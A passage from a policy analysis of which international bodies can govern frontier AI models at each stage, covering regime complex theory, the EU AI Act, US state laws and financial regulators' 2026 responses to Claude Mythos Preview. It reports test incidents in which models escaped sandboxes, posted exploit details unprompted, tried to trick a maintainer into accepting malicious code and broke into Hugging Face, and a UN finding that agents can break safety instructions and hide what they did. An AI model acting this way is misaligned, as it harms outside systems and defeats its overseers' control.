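Finally, somebody can manage the overlaps deliberately, which the political scientist Sebastian Oberthür calls "interplay management". Van Asselt and Zelli (2012), in *Connect the Dots*, think this is the more useful subject for debate, because climate governance is already fragmented and people still have to decide how to link its parts. Abbott (2013), in *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, says leading organisations should build links and support weaker institutions. An organisation managing the overlaps needs information from across the institutions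 involved, enough standing for others to listen, and a reason to do work that its own members may not value.

### What if there is nothing to overlap?

Almost everything so far assumes that some institution already deals with the subject. Without one, governments have no competent forum to shop for and other bodies have no authority to defer to. Deliberate management is a partial exception, because Abbott's version includes encouraging new institutions where there are gaps. But the manager would still have to persuade states to give the new institution powers.

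The research on overlap therefore fits an AI assistant for radiologists, which may come under rules on medical devices, privacy and trade, much better than it fits a model that a company uses only in-house. Chesterman (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance. Chesterman agrees with Maas that AI mostly speeds up or transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, and thinks existing law can handle problems such as bias and product safety. Chesterman sees the serious deficit as the absence of red lines, especially for AI that people could not control or contain.

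New rules can be easier to write where none exist. Raustiala and Victor contrast the plant negotiations with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its negotiators also disagreed, but they had no earlier rules on those chemicals to work around, so they could turn a political bargain into precise limits with clear deadlines. Their main legal worry was that the treaty's trade restrictions might conflict with trade law, so they drafted those restrictions narrowly. If states did agree about training or testing frontier models, they might find it easier to write rules there than in medicine or banking, where many institutions already have a stake.

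Keohane and Victor point out that new technology made it cheap to replace the ozone-depleting chemicals, which changed what governments and companies wanted. More generally, they expect a strong common regime when nearly all the most powerful states want much the same thing. When those states disagree, a subject may remain ungoverned even though everybody has noticed it. On this explanation, states chose the gap, or at least made choices that produced it.

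Another explanation is that no one wants to take responsibility for the subject. Charli Carpenter studied why campaigning groups neglect some important causes. Alter and Meunier summarise one of her findings, that a cause can fail because it crosses the domains of too many groups for any one to make it its own. This is the closest finding in the literature to the complaint about general-purpose AI. A model that can attack hospitals, banks and airlines concerns all their regulators, and each may regard it as mainly somebody else's problem.

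Research on campaigning groups is still weak evidence about international bodies, because campaigning groups need a distinctive cause to raise money, whereas a UN agency has a mandate and member states that can order it to act. Some international bodies also seek out new subjects instead of avoiding them. According to Keohane and Victor, the G8, a club of rich countries, took up climate change easily because it already existed and was always looking for agenda items. The UN refugee agency reinterpreted its mandate as the politics around it changed. But the International Court of Justice's 1996 decision on nuclear weapons shows that such expansion has legal limits.

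The two explanations call for different remedies. If everyone leaves a subject to someone else, states need to make an institution responsible for it, which may be fairly easy. Disagreement between powerful states is much harder to resolve, because it would continue inside any institution newly given responsibility.

Neither explanation covers companies in much depth. Most research on regime complexes starts from what states want, but Chesterman stresses that a few firms decide which frontier models to build, how fast and with what safeguards. States can still control markets and the supply of chips. But even if they agreed on a rule, an international body would depend on developers for information, as METR did at Anthropic. Researchers who apply a theory developed for seeds and emissions can easily underestimate this dependence.

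### Does the theory fit only half of AI?

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, offers a more radical objection to applying regime complex theory here. Max divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across many fields, into two kinds. "Low-AGI" covers systems that companies sell to the public, and "high-AGI" covers systems that states develop for defence and intelligence.

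Max argues that a regime complex is a set of institutions dealing with one problem from different angles. Commercial AI fits that description because standards bodies, regulators and companies overlap but share some basic commitments. State AI doesn't fit, because NATO's and China's military AI programmes are opposed security systems rather than two attempts to govern a common problem. They don't share norms, reveal their abilities or let the other side verify anything. So Max regards the fragmentation as a lasting feature of two separate domains and thinks better institutional design could not repair it.

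Max is right that we learn little from counting forums when the main powers want to defeat each other. The claim that the two domains can remain apart is weaker. It relies on Tom Casier's 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, in which trade and energy cooperation survived a deep political crisis. Max treats that as a stable balance, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU imposed sweeping sanctions and cut its imports of Russian gas by more than half. Max does allow that governments can deliberately extend a conflict into commerce, but they did so on such a scale that the example is weak evidence that the domains can stay apart.

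General-purpose models further blur the line between commercial and state systems. Max expects state systems to have a different design, with closed and more predictable components. That may be true of a finished weapon, but the model inside it could be the same as a commercial one. Claude Mythos 5 was a company's product, and its behaviour in a British government test was a security problem for strangers on the internet. Max acknowledges that commercial advances flow into state programmes, that some firms work on both kinds of system, and that governments fight over which side of the line a technology belongs on. If so, the line can separate uses and policies but not newly trained models, because the same model may go on to serve a bank, an army or both.

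Rivalry does not rule out institutions either. Keohane and Victor cite arms control as an example of cooperation through small steps, in which each side moves only after the other has. Each side must therefore be able to see what the other has done, which is hard with software, so Max may still be right about military AI in practice.

For risks that arise before AI is used, the distinction between upstream and downstream is more helpful than the one between commercial and state AI. Internal deployment, for example, can be entirely commercial, yet there may be no overlapping international institutions that cover it.

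### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the research on overlap applies to AI, products should have the most international rules, and training, testing and internal use the fewest. A body with real powers over those upstream stages would count against this prediction and largely refute the middle claim.

This research predicts that new dangers will first reach the bodies that can respond most easily. After models showed new cyber abilities in 2026, we would therefore expect sectoral bodies to have told banks or airlines to strengthen their defences, and general forums to have discussed the models themselves. If a sectoral body obtained early warning from developers, or changed what they released, that would show that the divided system can act at an earlier stage than its mandates suggest.

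If the account based on plant genes is right, older technologies that states divided among several bodies should show the worst conflicts where two sets of rules meet, with vague wording and delays of years. Genetic engineering is the obvious test. The account is too pessimistic if the institutions governing genetic engineering quickly settled on consistent rules even though powerful states disagreed. If those institutions agreed on who did what and still left a serious risk that none of them was responsible for, something other than overlap caused the gap.

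Gaps should close fastest when powerful states want the same thing and have a practical way to get it, whether through a new institution or an old one. It would be more damaging to the case for sectoral governance if those states recognised a risk and were willing and able to control it, but it went uncontrolled for years because it crossed too many mandates. Nanomaterials, refrigerants and credit derivatives all crossed the usual boundaries between sectors, so we can check whether this happened with any of them.

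Forum shopping should be common only where the choice of forum affects something that matters, such as binding rules, money or recognition. Governments may still compete over which AI forum leads, but a developer gains little from choosing between two bodies when neither can require anything of it.

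## Which international bodies can act on an AI model, and at what stage?

To test the prediction that international rules cluster around products, we need to know what each institution that deals with AI is allowed to do and how early it may do it, not just how many such institutions there are.

### More than a hundred institutions

The political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the fullest count of AI governance institutions, coding more than a hundred for a 2025 paper on the AI regime complex. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) builds on that paper and summarises its findings that no institution has authority over the rest, the field is centred on Europe, and the institutions differ little in what they do.

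The method comes from research on other regime complexes. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, an earlier version of the mapping, used four dimensions: scale (how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how much they overlap) and hierarchy (whether any outranks the others). Its data ran from 2015 to 2024, before the UN General Assembly founded a scientific panel on AI in 2025. A later handbook chapter, Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), compares AI with other transnational issues and still describes the arrangements for governing AI as nascent and only partly overlapping.

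The weak division of labour is slight evidence against the hope that competing bodies will each specialise. But it is early, and Tallberg, Erman and colleagues thought in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the complex of institutions was only just forming. The concentration in Europe may matter more, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and an institution can hardly supervise a company whose government has not joined.

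Guey and colleagues coded fifteen prominent institutions and agreements, mainly to see where China's proposed AI organisation would fit. They gave each one a point for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, scored four out of five, but nobody has to follow them. An institution may therefore have most of these features and still have no power over a model. Neither mapping shows at what stage of a model's life each body can act.

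### Powers at each stage

The table below shows the greatest power each body has under its present mandate. "Bind" means it can make rules with legal force, usually for governments, which must then apply them to companies. "Recommend" means it can publish voluntary standards or guidance. "Gather" means it collects evidence from volunteers or public sources. A conference where ministers discuss AI gets no mark.

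| Body | Training | Testing and security | Internal use | Release | Products and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | None | None | None | None | Bind, for aviation |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | None | None | None | None | Bind, for shipping |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Recommend, for health | Recommend, for health | None | Recommend, for health | Recommend; bind on outbreaks |
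| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | None | None | None | None | Recommend, for networks |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | None, except on working conditions | None | None | None | Bind, for work, where ratified |
| Financial standard-setters | None | None | None | None | Recommend |
| OECD and G7 | Recommend and gather | Recommend and gather | Recommend, in general terms | Recommend and gather | Recommend and gather |
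| UNESCO | Recommend | Recommend | Recommend, in general terms | Recommend | Recommend |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Mostly none | Bind, if a test could affect rights | Unclear | Bind, where ratified | Bind, where ratified |
| Network of national AI institutes | None | Gather; recommend methods | None | Gather | Gather |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Gather | Gather | Gather | Gather | Gather |
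| European Union (AI Act) | Bind, for models meant for the EU market | Bind, for models meant for the EU market | Unclear | Bind | Bind |

The binding powers are mostly on the right, as the theory predicts, but the left side is not empty. Several entries need explanation.

### What the sectoral bodies can do

ICAO and the IMO have the strongest powers of the six sectoral entries. Parties to the IMO's main safety treaty must apply its rules to ships that fly their flags, and amendments take effect automatically unless enough governments object. The IMO could therefore require tests of an AI system that steers a ship, but it has no comparable power over the company that trained the underlying model. The IMO is also slow compared with frontier developers, which now release new models several times a year. Under a 2025 plan, it would adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and have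 a binding one in force in 2032.

Although its mandate is health, the WHO has given advice about training general-purpose models. In 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, with more than forty recommendations for governments, technology companies and health providers. Some were for the developers of the general-purpose models.

The WHO probably could not give orders about how an AI model is trained. Its constitution lets it make binding regulations on a short list of subjects, such as the safety of medicines and "diagnostic procedures for international use". A lawyer might fit an AI diagnostic tool under that heading, but hardly the training run behind it. The WHO's best-known binding rules, the International Health Regulations, require countries to report unusual disease outbreaks whatever their origin. If somebody used a model to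 help design a pathogen, the duty to report would begin only when people fell ill.

The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, makes binding rules about the radio spectrum, but its technical standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. It also hosts large meetings on AI. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises one that the ITU organised with 53 other UN entities and drew people from around 170 countries. The meeting gave the ITU no new power over AI developers.

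ILO conventions bind the countries that ratify them. They can protect the people who label training data, which gives the ILO a little influence at the start of a model's development. They can also limit how employers use software to manage workers, but they do not determine what abilities a model may have.

The Basel Committee has great influence over banks, but its charter gives its decisions no legal force. Its members promise to put its standards into their own law, and mostly do. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, works in much the same way. Both bodies can still be quick and influential, though their conduct in 2026 would test this. But they act through bank supervisors, not through anyone who supervises AI developers.

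### The bodies without a sector

In 2023, the G7 group of industrial democracies adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. The G7 asks developers to identify and reduce risks before they release a system, and to protect the model's weights against theft. These are among the risks that sectoral rules miss.

In 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with the code. A developer fills in a standard questionnaire about how it assesses risks, secures its systems and governs itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reports make companies easier to compare, and a company that has described its safeguards in public may find it awkward to drop them. But nobody audits the answers, and companies aren't legally required to report.

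The G7 might still create something firmer than the questionnaire. Its 2026 talks in France included incident sharing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A duty to share incidents would be more useful than the questionnaire, because regulators learn more from a failed test than from a description of a testing policy.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the text with the broadest scope. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI covers a system's whole life, from research to disposal, and nearly every country adopted it. The recommendation is addressed to governments, which are free to ignore it, and UNESCO wrote it before most current concerns about frontier models arose. Its principles are also too general to give regulators much to enforce at any stage.

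The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that activities within an AI system's lifecycle respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies' AI activities, though they can choose how.

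The treaty excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore does not cover a test inside a sealed computer, but it may cover one that gives an agent access to the open internet. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers AISI's July exercise, in which Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer, and the treaty has no inspectors who could check.

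Its reach is also uneven. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the others were rich OECD members, and none were African.

The body with the most relevant expertise may be the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the new name fairly describes its mandate. Institutes such as AISI use it to compare testing methods and run joint exercises. If they agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, an institute in Tokyo can interpret a result from London.

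The network has no right to see a model. When an institute tests one before release, it normally relies on an agreement with the developer, who could decline to renew it. Guey and colleagues rate the network's membership as the narrowest of their fifteen cases and class it as a group that admits members by shared values. Non-members may adopt its methods, but the network cannot obtain information about a Chinese developer's unreleased model by asking its own members.

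### What the UN's Panel and Dialogue may do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Both bodies are limited to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Under the resolution, they are to write one summary report a year and may add briefs on subjects they think necessary. Their assessments must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can explain that a safeguard does not work but cannot tell governments to require another.

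The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works from existing research. It may consult outside experts, but the resolution gives it no right to test a model, enter a laboratory or demand documents. The Panel's *FAQ* describes it as an "early-warning system", but it can warn governments only about dangers that somebody has already disclosed, not about a dangerous ability that a developer has kept to itself.

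However, the Panel's findings do not need UN approval, which is an advantage for a body that answers to every government in the world, including those that host the developers.

Secondary accounts disagree about when the Panel started. Its own FAQ gives 3 March 2026 as the date of the inaugural meeting, at which it elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. That meeting took place online, and Guterres addressed it (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In April, *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) reported that the members were still preparing to meet in person for the first time. Some of the later dates in secondary accounts probably refer to that gathering.

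The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after it first met, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. In its announcement of the preliminary report (2026), it said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. This timing problem applies to frontier models in general, and an annual report can ease it only a little.

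The Panel's September brief is a better test of what it can add. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Panel announced its analysis of the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

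The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, and it discussed practices from aviation and medicine that might help. No sectoral body had a mandate over the test, yet a UN body published an assessment of it about two months later. This suggests that international institutions can learn about events before a model's release. But OpenAI had disclosed the incident, and the Panel could not have compelled it to.

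A third publication, on the abilities countries need to benefit from AI, followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that models' safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. A national regulator that tests a model only in English could miss this weakness.

Governments discuss the Panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. They can compare national approaches and look for common ground there, but the Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Its first full session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, attracted more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

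The formal product was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI has both benefits and risks, and countries need the capacity to use it well; large divides remain in computing power, data and skills; governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, throughout the life of AI systems; and nobody can govern AI alone.

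Few, if any, governments would disagree with these four points, but none of the points sets out what a developer should do before it trains, tests or uses a frontier model. The resolution would allow more, since its list of topics includes the development of safe and secure AI and of open models. But for many of the governments in Geneva, getting access to AI was probably more urgent than securing the weights of a model in California.

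The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will be harder because its co-chairs must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard for governments to agree on more than the minimum acceptable to all. The arrangement may not be permanent, because the General Assembly can reconsider both bodies when it reviews its digital agreements in 2027. Until then, they depend on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

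### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law that applies to a model before anyone builds a product on it. The Act sets duties for all general-purpose models, mainly on documentation and copyright, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU.

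The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A rough estimate for a language model is six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a fragment of training text):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of training text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply.

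This test is useful because a developer can calculate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. But compute is only a proxy. Better training methods may make a smaller model dangerous, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer of a model above it can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

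Developers of models in the stricter group must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from its development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against attack.

These duties don't depend on whether a hospital, a bank or an airline will use the model. In 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a more detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

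However, the Act's obligations still depend on sale. Its definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A developer has to prepare during training if it intends to sell the model in Europe, but may have no obligations under the Act if it never intends to sell it there.

The status of models used only inside a company is unclear. A passage in the Act's preamble suggests that a model is not on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is not settled whether a model that writes much of the code for the next public model is "essential" to that product, and billions of euros could depend on the answer.

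The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. By the end of 2026, the Commission will have had its full powers for about five months, too short a time to know how it will use them against a powerful foreign company.

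OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office as well as to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which is an encouraging early sign. But the article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", which suggests doubt about the mandate, and one report from a company that also disclosed the incident publicly does not prove that the duty would make an unwilling company report.

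Schwab and colleagues describe the more sceptical view of the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The delays that the Commission proposed in 2025 mostly concerned high-risk products and left the duties for large models in place, so his criticism of the delays applies more to the Act's sectoral rules. His political criticism is harder to answer, because almost all the developers are foreign and their governments may treat a fine as a trade dispute.

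The extent of the Act's influence beyond Europe is also uncertain. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. The opposing argument is that the code of practice applies to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems more plausible for security and testing, because securing the European copy of a model's weights does not protect the model if an identical copy is exposed elsewhere.

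The EU is an unusual international body. Countries founded it by treaty, as they did ICAO, but it makes law that applies directly to companies and covers most of the economy. If the EU counts as an international body here, the middle claim is already false for the largest models that developers plan to sell in Europe. The claim still holds for models that stay inside a company or never enter the European market, and for people whose governments cannot enforce European law.

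### National and state laws

Other countries have mostly not followed. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting serious incidents. By the end of July 2026, sixteen had some rules in at least three of these areas, which is good coverage on paper.

Most of the provisions have little force. Only 22% were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the responsible institutions had mandates older than the technology. Several countries had created bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies could act on what they found. A country with a capable testing institute can therefore still need the developer's cooperation, as the international network does.

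Schwab and colleagues say that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding developer duties in the sample. But neither country hosts a frontier developer, so a company that disliked the rules could withhold its product there without relocating any staff.

The United States has much more leverage but no comparable federal law, so some states have passed their own. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

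These laws could matter more than most international agreements because they apply where the companies are based. But they may not last. CERRE (2026), a Brussels research centre, describes an unresolved tension between the states and a federal government that wants to win a technological race with China.

They also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. The incident in which a careful maintainer refused malicious code from AISI's agent was close to such a case. LawAI also mentions recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for events like the one at Hugging Face.

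California requires large developers to regularly send its emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. No international body can impose an equivalent requirement. The office may share these summaries with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign regulators and international bodies are not among the listed recipients.

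## What did international bodies do in 2026 when models showed new cyber abilities?

Two events in 2026 show how these powers work in practice. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could break into computer networks with little human help. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither danger depended on anyone using a model in a bank, a hospital or an aircraft.

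### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners. (Mythos 5, the model that misbehaved in AISI's July test, came later.) The company had not set out to give the model hacking skills. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), quotes its explanation that they "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. The model also escaped from a closed test environment, emailed a researcher and, without being told to, posted on public websites details of how to exploit a flaw.

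In July, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin that summarizes the outside evidence. It relies on AISI's set of 95 narrow tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw that the testers have planted. Mythos Preview succeeded on 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any model before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, succeeded on 71.4%.

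Adrian and colleagues report a score of 73% for Mythos Preview, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. By either figure, a second company had a comparable model within weeks, so Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders a short head start at best.

Both models also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack, in some of their ten attempts. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek's. But they give no test results showing that the cheaper models can complete the attack, so the low cost of an attempt doesn't show that a successful attack would cost that little.

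The effect on real software is harder to measure. Aldasoro and colleagues counted newly published "critical" vulnerabilities, which score at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. There were about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. They warn that the counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The last figure covers only about seven weeks, starting before Anthropic's announcement. A rising count can be good news if defenders are finding the flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser, for example, fixed six times as many security bugs per month after the announcement as before it.

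### Six months of responses

Financial institutions and security agencies responded in this order:

- 12 April: Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned in a CBS interview, which Adrian and colleagues cite, that the global monetary system was not ready for AI cyber threats. The IMF and the World Bank held their spring meetings in Washington in the days that followed.
- 15 April: Reuters reported that the European Central Bank planned to question bankers about the new model, according to a reference in the BIS bulletin.
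- 15 May: Britain's finance ministry, central bank and financial conduct regulator told firms to plan for the risks. In Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), they are on record that frontier models already outperform skilled practitioners at cyber work, at greater speed and lower cost.
- 19 May: The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and to map the cyber risks from AI models, as Aldasoro and colleagues report.
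- 10 June: The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, published a draft of 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The date comes from a blog post by elmerdata, *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*.
- 22 June: The cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes" (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) urged leaders to give attackers fewer ways in and to patch software faster.
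- 31 August: The FSB published a letter about frontier AI, among other risks, from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England.
- 12 October: The FSB published a second letter from Bailey and announced that it had finished the practices on adopting AI.

The IMF staff note appeared in June. In September, the BIS published *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a paper on how financial authorities were responding.

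Finance has institutions that can react quickly. Georgieva spoke five days after Anthropic's announcement, and the G7 ministers agreed on a text within six weeks, which is fast for seven governments. Authorities didn't need to negotiate a new mandate before telling banks to patch their software. According to a Bank of England speech, cyber resilience had been a priority for the Bank and its G7 colleagues for over a decade. Aldasoro and colleagues point to guidance from 2016, 2020 and 2021 on withstanding cyberattacks and recovering from them.

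Aldasoro and colleagues also give an economic reason for financial authorities to be involved. A bank that looks for flaws in widely used software pays the whole cost of the search, but much of the benefit goes to the software's other users, so banks will search less than they should. Authorities can correct this by organising joint searches and helping firms share the results. This work needs people who know the sector, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences belong where people use the technology.

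It is less clear how much the responses changed. Most of the advice would have been sensible in 2020. In *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’* (Nayyar, 2026), the Australian analyst Nayyar welcomes the Five Eyes statement but thinks that basic cyber risk management will not be enough. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF illustrate part of the difficulty with figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, attackers took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they compromised to others on the same network, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. That is too fast for any committee to respond, so Adrian and colleagues want firms to build networks that limit the damage from a successful break-in, which they admit is expensive and difficult.

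Before Mythos Preview appeared, the FSB had been gathering information about AI, but mainly about how financial firms adopt it and how heavily they depend on a few suppliers. In October 2025 it recommended that authorities track both through surveys and shared data. A supervisor could use such data to find out that two hundred banks rent the same model, but not to learn what an unreleased model could do to those banks.

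### "Within its mandate and expertise"

Bailey sent the first letter on 28 August to finance ministers and central bank governors who were about to meet in North Carolina, Euronews reported (Vasques, 2026). Most of it covered familiar worries such as debt and share prices, and only three paragraphs dealt with frontier AI. In those, Bailey named cyber risk as the most immediate concern for the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on the same few technology providers.

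Bailey also asked financial firms to prepare for an attack that disrupts many of them at once. He wanted them to be able to rebuild their critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law firm's blog.

Bailey's central complaint was that "many jurisdictions do not have the protocols in place" for developing, releasing and deploying advanced models, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. Bailey thought this increased the risks for finance and other sectors. The Financial Stability Board (2026) said in its press release that Bailey wanted jurisdictions to support safe and responsible release as a priority. The Board promised only to look at what steps it could take itself "within its mandate and expertise".

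The FSB had traced the risk to its source but had to ask someone else to deal with it, because its mandate is limited to finance, much as the WHO's was limited to health in the 1996 nuclear weapons case. The FSB's members are financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial bodies.

PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* interprets the letter as a call for financial regulators to push safety controls upstream. The letter does call for upstream controls, but this interpretation overstates the regulators' power. The FSB addressed its request to jurisdictions as a whole, and the letter went to finance ministers, who often have little control over AI policy. In Britain, for example, AISI belongs to the science and technology department.

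Bailey's complaint is also less alarming than it sounds. Most countries host no frontier developer, so it may not matter much whether they have a procedure for releasing frontier models, though it matters a great deal whether the United States and China have one. A single good procedure in the right country could protect banks everywhere, provided that its government kept using it and cared about foreign banks.

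In October the FSB returned to AI adoption, which is what financial firms do with AI after a developer has released it. The AI document it delivered to the G20 covered responsible adoption, and the FSB said that safe adoption would stay on its agenda the following year, according to the announcement that Basar (2026) reprinted in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

Alexander Martin of The Record, a cybersecurity news site, points out in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) that the FSB's August letter followed a summer in which models attacked outside systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. We therefore can't treat the letter purely as a response to Mythos Preview, or count the five months before it as the FSB's reaction time. It may have taken those attacks to persuade a financial body to write about how developers release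 models.

### Could financial supervisors reach the developers?

Adrian and colleagues recommend that financial supervisors, where their mandates allow, more closely oversee the technology companies that financial firms depend on, including AI providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets European supervisors examine technology suppliers they have designated as critical to finance. If enough banks come to depend on one AI developer, supervisors could gain some authority over it without a new international treaty.

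Supervising AI developers as critical suppliers to banks would help with one of the risks. A supervisor wants to know whether the bank's service will keep running, so it might well ask how the developer protects its servers. It has much less reason to ask whether an unreleased model can attack a power station. This supervision also wouldn't help if attackers used a model that no bank buys.

The answers to the four test questions are mixed for Mythos Preview. No international financial body had a mandate over its training, testing or release. These bodies could see the danger only because Anthropic let them. The company published a 244-page description of the model on the day of the announcement, and AISI published its own test results six days later. The BIS and IMF papers relied on this evidence rather than on new tests of the model.

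The international bodies issued useful advice in time, but they had that time because Anthropic decided to restrict the model. No regulator had ordered the restriction, and none could have extended it to GPT-5.5. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of critical financial systems should help test new models before release. This would warn defenders earlier, although the operators would still need developers to invite them.

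The rules did not conflict, largely because the international bodies had issued advice and promises but no new rules. The G7, the Five Eyes agencies and the FSB all wanted much the same things.

### Energy, health and telecommunications

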